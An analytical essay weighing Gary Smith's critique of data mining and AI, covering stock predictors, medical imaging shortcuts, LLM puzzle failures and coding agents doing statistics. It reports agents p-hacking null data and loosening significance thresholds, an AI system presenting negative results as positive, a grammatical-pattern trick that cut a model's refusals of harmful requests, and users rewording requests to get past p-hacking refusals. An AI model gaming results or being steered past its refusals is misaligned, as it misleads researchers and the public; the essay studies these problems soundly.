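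The paper did offer two kinds of predictor, bitcoin's own momentum and public attention, and it measured attention by Google searches and Twitter posts. Liu and Tsyvinski checked both with a kind of holdout test. For searches, they used the first two years of data to decide what counted as high or low attention, then looked at later weeks. Bitcoin returned an average of 8.10% in the week after the highest attention and 0.70% in the week after the lowest. But those later weeks were also in the paper's full-sample results, so they weren't fresh data.

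Smith and Owen Rosebeck tested Liu and Tsyvinski's correlations on fresh data. *Torturing data to predict bitcoin prices* reports that seven of the 14 search correlations and three of the seven Twitter correlations had looked promising, but all ten were useless in the following year. Smith also suspects that Liu and Tsyvinski tried other time windows and dropped the ones that failed. For example, they compared bitcoin searches with the previous four weeks but didn't do the same for searches about bitcoin hacks. The suspicion is reasonable, but he has no record of any discarded attempts.

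One year is a short test for something as volatile as bitcoin. In their original study (*Review of Financial Studies*, 2021), Liu and Tsyvinski found that a one-standard-deviation increase in searches predicted a return 1.84 percentage points higher the next week, while weekly returns had a standard deviation of 16.64%. If both figures had stayed the same, 52 weeks of data would have shown a significant effect only about one time in eight. The retest gives no reason to trust the search predictor, but it can't rule out a real effect of that size. Smith's account doesn't mention a retest of momentum.

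One correlation did last through the following year. Bitcoin still tended to move in the opposite direction to the shares of cardboard box makers. Smith calls this luck, and he is probably right, because if all 63 significant coefficients were flukes, about three should be significant again with the same sign. Passing a test on new data is weaker evidence for a pattern when many others were tested too.

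### Mined and published predictors

Smith chose these cases because they failed, so they can't show how often mined patterns fail in general. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, made a much more systematic comparison. They took about 200 published predictors of stock returns, such as a company's recent investment or the ratio of its book value to its market value. Each predictor gives a trading strategy, which is to buy the stocks it ranks highest and bet against those it ranks lowest.

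To find the mined predictors, they combined 242 accounting variables into 29,315 ratios without asking whether any of them made sense. For each published predictor, they searched the same years of data and kept the ratios with a t-statistic above 2, roughly the usual 5% test. They compared how well the published and mined predictors did after those years.

The published predictors kept 53% of their original returns and the mined ones kept 51%. For a strategy that had earned 1% a month, the difference is 0.02 percentage points a month. Chen and colleagues also found little difference when they matched mined and published predictors more closely on their original returns and t-statistics.

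Theory didn't help much either. Finance researchers often argue that a predictor should last if it reflects a risk that investors want compensation for taking. The 36 predictors explained this way in journals lost about 71% of their returns, compared with 42% for the others, although the difference was only marginally significant. Only six predictors had support from the most elaborate mathematical models. One of them, based on companies' real estate holdings, earned 0.01% a month after the original study.

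If Smith's argument were right, the mined ratios should have done far worse. About 6,000 typically passed the first test, when chance alone would give about 1,300. The ratios overlap, so the count is rough, but it suggests that most of the survivors were not flukes. Chen and colleagues also looked at the 20 accounting items that worked best from 1963 to 1980, and all 20 belonged to themes that finance journals published later. On average, the items' returns did not fall from 1981 to 2004, but then they dropped to about 40% of the original level. If luck had produced the original returns, they should have fallen straight after 1980. The later drop looks more like a change in the market, perhaps because investors had learned about the patterns.

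This doesn't make mining a reliable way to get rich. When Chen and colleagues weighted companies by size, the return on the group of strategies with the strongest past record fell from 0.37% a month to 0.05% over 2004 to 2020. The results are also averages over thousands of strategies, so any one mined ratio could still be a coincidence.

The study by Chen and colleagues is also not a clean test of the theory-first research that Smith recommends, because some of the published predictors may be products of HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known). Chen and colleagues say it is hard to reject the possibility that academic research in this field is data mining. If so, their study compares open data mining with data mining that has a theory added afterwards. It shows that peer review and a respectable theory are poor guides to which patterns will last, but it can't show how well researchers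 would do if they fixed their hypotheses first.

The choice of data mattered much more. Chen and colleagues also mined stock ticker symbols, the short codes that identify companies on an exchange. They grouped companies by the first, second and third letters of their symbols and compared every pair of groups, which gave 3,160 strategies. Those that passed the same test earned about nothing afterwards. The accounting search was nearly ten times as large and did far better, so searching more variables doesn't necessarily give worse results; it depends on how many of them carry real information. Smith can fairly reply that accountants chose to record those 242 variables because they are relevant to understanding a business, so human judgement had already helped select the data.

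### Clever ticker symbols

Smith tested one of his own findings on later data. He and his colleagues had reported that companies with clever ticker symbols, such as Southwest Airlines' LUV, beat the market from 1984 to 2005. In *The Name Game*, Smith, Baer and Barry (2019) found that the original group beat the market again from 2006 to 2018, and so did a new group, which contained 20 stocks according to econlife (2021).

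The result for the original group is more convincing because the researchers had already named the stocks and the direction of the effect. The result for the new group is more doubtful because anyone choosing clever symbols after the fact may tend to think of companies that have done well, and 20 stocks is a small sample. In an informal check on the trading blog Daily Speculations, 20 stocks with unusual symbols gained 157% on average, compared with 132% for the average large American company, but the margin of error was so wide that the difference could easily be luck.

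The explanation is also incomplete. According to Mind Matters (2019), the researchers think a memorable symbol helps investors remember a company and makes them more likely to buy its shares. That could push up the price once, but it does not readily explain above-average returns for more than 30 years, since people who buy after the price has risen should normally earn less.

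## From data mining to machine learning and language models

Smith's case against AI starts from his complaint that data-mining programs in general don't know what their variables mean. He writes in Mind Matters that the data might as well carry labels like "&4qp#L". A person who sees that bitcoin moves with the shares of cardboard box makers can ask why, but a program has only the numbers, in which a coincidental correlation looks the same as a causal one. In Mind Matters' *AI Is Still a Delusion*, he applies this argument to software that diagnoses illnesses, assesses job applicants and picks stocks, and he borrows the computer scientist Judea Pearl's dismissive name for it, "curve fitting".

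Smith is right that the programs can't tell the difference, but their predictions don't have to fail. The computer that Chen and colleagues used to mine accounting ratios had no understanding of accounting, and its picks held up about as well as those of finance professors. Smith's own account is consistent with this. In Mind Matters' *Illusions*, he points out that a student's scores on two tests can predict each other although neither causes the other, because both depend on how well the student knows the material. A prediction needs some lasting structure behind the correlation. Whether that structure exists depends on the data, and a program can use it without identifying it.

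### Three companies and some funds

Smith's business examples are weaker evidence than they look. For example, Admiral, which he describes as Britain's largest car insurer, planned to base some of its prices on applicants' Facebook posts. Facebook's lawyers blocked the plan before it launched, so nobody found out whether the posts predicted accidents.

Yongqianbao, a Chinese company, reported that its algorithm judged loan applicants by how they used their phones, including whether they kept them charged and how many calls went unanswered. Smith notes that the company no longer exists. But companies close for many reasons, and he does not say how many of its borrowers failed to repay.

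Gild, which sold software for assessing programmers, is the most informative of the three. Its software found that several good programmers often visited a Japanese manga site, so it rated other visitors to the site more highly. The company's chief scientist agreed that the relationship was "obviously" not causal but thought the correlation was useful anyway. She said that the software kept changing the variables it relied on as correlations came and went. Smith takes this as a sign that the correlations were coincidences, since causal relationships would have lasted. That is plausible, but a correlation that isn't a coincidence can also disappear, for example if programmers lose interest in a website. The direct test would be whether the people Gild rated highly turned out to be good at their jobs, but Smith reports only a former employee's remark that customers hated the product.

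Smith reports that by the end of 2024, companies had launched ten investment funds run entirely by AI. All ten had done worse than the S&P 500 index of large American companies, with an average return of -1.50% a year against 8.55% for the index, and five had closed. Another 44 funds let people override the AI's trades, and 34 of those also did worse than the index. But most funds run by people lag the index too, so these figures don't show how much of the shortfall is due to AI.

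### Cues that work in one place only

A model can also fail because it relies on a pattern that exists in its training data but not elsewhere. In a well-known medical example, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed signs of pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. A network could also identify an image's source more than 99.9% of the time. A model could therefore do well by identifying the source and predicting pneumonia more often for Mount Sinai images.

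Zech's team measured performance by the chance that a model would rank a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Sorting the images by hospital alone scored 0.861. The model trained on both sets scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University. To test whether the hospital cue was responsible, the team selected training images so that pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, and the drop at Indiana disappeared. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the model did better on images from those hospitals but no better on images from Indiana.

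In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Chantal Shaib and colleagues found a similar weakness in language models, which had learned to associate certain grammatical patterns with certain subjects. A model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" may give the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same sequence of parts of speech. The team also added a pattern typical of harmless reasoning tasks to 1,000 harmful requests. OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, refused 40% of the original requests and 2.5% of the altered ones.

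Smith's simulations can't produce errors like these, because he makes every nuisance variable independent of the outcome. Collecting more data weakens a coincidental correlation, but more X-rays from the same two hospitals would only have confirmed that Mount Sinai images tend to show pneumonia. Smith's usual test, checking the pattern against fresh data, would also have missed the problem if the data had come from those hospitals. His complaint about meaning is more convincing here than in his own examples, because a radiologist knows that a patient's hospital is not a symptom.

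### Mining words

Smith makes the same argument about large language models (LLMs), which developers train to predict text. In his view, LLMs mine words as older programs mined numbers. They are inherently unreliable because they have no way to connect words to the world, and so can't determine whether a statement is true. More parameters, data and computing power won't help, he argues, because they don't supply that connection. Training by human experts improves the answers to prompts the experts anticipated, but they can't anticipate every prompt.

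He supports this with a list of mishaps. In one, an Air Canada chatbot gave a customer false information about bereavement fares, and the airline lost the resulting court case. The list shows that LLMs make serious mistakes, but it can't show how often they fail or whether the rate is falling. Smith himself makes a similar objection when newspapers report on an octopus that picks winners and ignore all the animals that don't.

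His most detailed test is in *Machine Learning Algos Often Fail* (Mind Matters, April 2025). In April 1986, the investment bank Merrill Lynch put a graph of oil prices and bond yields on the cover of a newsletter. The two had moved closely together since 1973, with a correlation of 0.9, and the bank's analysts suggested that if oil got cheaper, long-term interest rates could fall too. There was also a theory to explain the correlation, that inflation pushes up both.

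Smith explains that the theory confuses the level of prices with inflation, the rate at which they rise. Interest rates respond to inflation, so if oil jumped to a high price and stayed there, inflation would stop and interest rates would come back down. The Merrill Lynch graph implied instead that interest rates would stay at 14% for as long as oil stayed at $40.

He gave ChatGPT the same data and asked whether either variable could be used to predict the other. ChatGPT answered that bond yields could predict oil prices, and cited published research in support. According to Smith, the research was about changes in oil prices, and ChatGPT misread it as being about their level, which is much the same mistake as Merrill Lynch's. He then showed what the old relationship would have predicted:

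| Year | Known value | Predicted from 1973–1986 data | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Oil above $130 a barrel | 10-year bond rate above 30% | 4% |
| 2020 | 10-year bond rate of 0.62% | Oil at -$26 a barrel | $41 |

The table shows clearly how badly a strong correlation can fail, but it is weaker evidence about ChatGPT. The forecasts come from a line that Smith fitted to the old data, not from ChatGPT. The 2008 forecast predicts bond yields from oil prices, which ChatGPT had advised against, calling the evidence for it "less evident". The 2020 forecast is fairer evidence against ChatGPT. Smith also picked the two variables, so ChatGPT didn't find the pattern by searching. Its error was in its reading of research papers, and Smith reports one answer to one prompt. He says the difference between ChatGPT and the Merrill Lynch analysts is that people can learn the general lesson, but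 he didn't test whether newer models have learned it.

### How language models differ from stepwise regression

Smith's simulated researcher searches one small data set, keeps whatever passes a 5% test, and never revisits the choice. By contrast, a language model in training predicts the next word in a passage, a program adjusts its parameters to make the actual word more likely, and the process repeats over an enormous amount of text. If the model picks up a coincidence from one passage, it will make worse predictions in others, and the adjustments will tend to remove it. Similarly, adding observations in Smith's simulations made coincidences much less harmful. Double descent also shows that a model with a very large number of parameters can still predict new data well. But training does not remove errors that are common in the text itself, or cues like the grammatical patterns that Shaib's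 team found.

Developers then train the model on problems with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics questions and programs that must pass a set of tests. They reward it for correct answers, regardless of how typical the wording is. Smith grants that such later training makes LLMs more accurate and useful, but denies that it makes them intelligent. His objection that trainers can't anticipate every prompt would be decisive if models could only repeat what they had been trained on.

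Recent mathematics is strong evidence that language models can do more. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by one of its models. Some of them solve problems that had been open for decades, so the model can't have found those proofs in its training data. About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In the post *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven Lean specialists write that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems" (Avigad, Buzzard et al., 2026).

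Proofs also show that searching without a theory is safe when the check is reliable. Lean rejects an invalid proof no matter how many the model has tried, so a longer search can only find more valid ones. With a statistical test at the 5% significance level, a longer search finds more flukes. Smith's argument applies where the check is unreliable, as it usually is in statistics.

Somebody still has to make sure that the computer has checked the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of two lines of code that seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3, but the statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves a conjecture that had been open since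 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might assume it did. Smith's point about meaning still applies here, since Lean can verify a proof without understanding what the mathematician wanted to prove.

Weather forecasting is closer to the data mining Smith describes, because there is no exact check and the model has to find patterns in past data. Google DeepMind trained its GenCast model on weather records from 1979 to 2018 without giving it the equations of physics. Ilan Price and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, compared its forecasts for 2019 with those of the leading European system, which does use those equations, on 1,320 combinations of weather variable, altitude and time ahead. GenCast was more accurate on 97.2% of them.

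This is hard to reconcile with a general claim that patterns without theory are unreliable, but the conditions were unusually good. The laws of physics don't change when forecasters discover a pattern, whereas traders who discover a pattern in stock prices can make it disappear. The data also incorporated theory, because the records combine measurements with the output of a physics-based model.

### Getting easy questions right every time

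Smith's other evidence about LLMs comes from simple puzzles. He asked ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot and Gemini how many weighings it takes to find the heavier of two coins with a balance scale. The answer is one, but ChatGPT and Copilot both added a third coin, and Gemini put both coins on the same side of the scale. He later asked GPT-5 to explain Will Rogers's joke that when the Okies moved from Oklahoma to California, they raised the average intelligence of both states. The joke works if the migrants were below average in Oklahoma but above average in California. GPT-5 got the explanation wrong in five of six tries.

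Models have since improved on questions of this kind. SimpleBench tests everyday reasoning with more than 200 questions, many of them tricks. Nine people averaged 83.7%, compared with 81.9% for Claude Fable. The site's statement that the people outscored every model tested is now crossed out.

But GPT-5's one correct answer in six points to a problem that average scores can hide. In a November 2026 study, *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. They arranged the questions in groups of four close variants and gave them to 18 models several times. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group.

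This result supports Smith's claim that LLMs are unreliable, and the lower figure is the one that matters to a business that needs the right answer every time. But it overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the team built each group around a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. It also doesn't support his explanation very well. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and each of the top five models could get at least one answer right in every group. The gap between a model's best and its consistent performance ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Such large differences between models would be odd if unreliability were built into the technology and beyond repair.

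### AI agents as data miners

Smith's argument applies most directly when people use AI to do statistics. In *A Sloppy “AI Scientist” Could Make the Science Crisis Much Worse* (Mind Matters, 2024), he and the technology writer Jeffrey Funk criticised the "AI Scientist", a system that its developers said could come up with ideas, run experiments and write a paper for less than $15. They objected that the developers had used their own automated reviewer to judge the papers. They added that human reviewers might be no better, since 19 publishers had printed 243 papers written at least partly by SCIgen, a program that strings together random computer science jargon. The developers had also admitted that their system sometimes presented negative results as positive. Smith and Funk feared a flood of useless papers that were good enough to get past reviewers.

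The finance researchers Novy-Marx and Velikov then showed how easily someone could produce such a flood. In *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2026), they searched more than 30,000 possible predictors of stock returns and kept 95 that passed a strict set of tests. For each predictor, they had LLMs write several complete papers, each with a different theory to explain why it worked. In the 2025 working-paper version, some of the generated papers cited research that didn't exist. Novy-Marx and Velikov warn that generating papers this way could "industrialize" HARKing.

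The 95 predictors may well be real, since they passed demanding tests. But the theories are worthless as evidence, because an LLM can supply several for any pattern and nothing in the data favours one over another. This weakens Smith's first antidote, the demand for a plausible reason, because such reasons were never hard to find and now take almost no effort to produce.

Many researchers already rely on coding agents, which are LLMs that can open files, write programs and run them. A survey in early 2026 found that 39% of economists used them regularly. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) tested whether such agents search for significant results themselves. They gave the agents made-up data from a trial of an employment programme, with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, including earnings, debt and health, each measured after six and 12 months.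 The programme had no effect on any of the outcomes. The researchers asked each agent for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let it choose the outcome, the participants to include and the details of the regression.

Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time, and the highest rate among the four agents tested was 98%. An honest single test would have given 5%. Someone who tried all 18 outcomes and reported the best would get a significant result about 60% of the time if the outcomes were independent. Reaching 98% would take about 76 independent tests, so the agents with the highest rates must also have searched through subgroups or regressions. Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but this didn't work because they had also used the data to decide which tests to count.

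The request for a compelling finding encourages this behaviour, and other instructions can produce less of it. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers told Claude Code and Codex to choose, among defensible methods, the result closest to a given hypothesis. Over 20 runs each, the share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for Claude Code and from 23.4% to 24.7% for Codex, and both changes were small enough to be chance. Claude Code's conclusions shifted more than its estimates did. In one run, it loosened its threshold so that a p-value of 0.10 would qualify.

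AI agents sometimes refuse an explicit request to p-hack, but a user can get around the refusal by rewording the request. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) quotes a user who asked an agent to look for "valid reasons" to remove an inconvenient date from an experiment. The company now audits finished sessions for this kind of request. Analysts' time used to limit how many comparisons anyone could try, but agents have mostly removed that limit.

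Agents do have one advantage over human data miners, which is that a researcher can wipe their memory and run them again. The researcher can therefore check whether an agent drew its target after the shot. Gunsilius and colleagues do this by giving the agent the same instructions and many random subsamples of the data. They sort the subsamples by whether the agent's original analysis looks at least as impressive there as it did at first. If the agent picks that analysis more often when it looks impressive, the results were influencing its choice. The corrected p-value is

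p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

where p is the original p-value, a is how often the agent picks the same analysis when it looks impressive, and b is how often it picks it otherwise. If a and b are equal, the p-value doesn't change. If p is 0.03, a is 60% and b is 20%, the corrected value is 0.085, which is no longer significant.

In simulations, this brought the rate of false findings down to nearly 5%. It requires many runs, and it works poorly with vague requests such as "find me something interesting", because the agent may rarely choose the same analysis twice. It also can't correct for a person who keeps changing the instructions after seeing the results.

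*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, describes a simpler safeguard. The agent's program logs every method it tries, and the researcher tests the results on holdout data only after the search ends. In a test on combining economic forecasts, separate agents found methods that beat the original study's benchmarks. The log also shows how many methods were tried, a number that human researchers who torture their data usually leave out.
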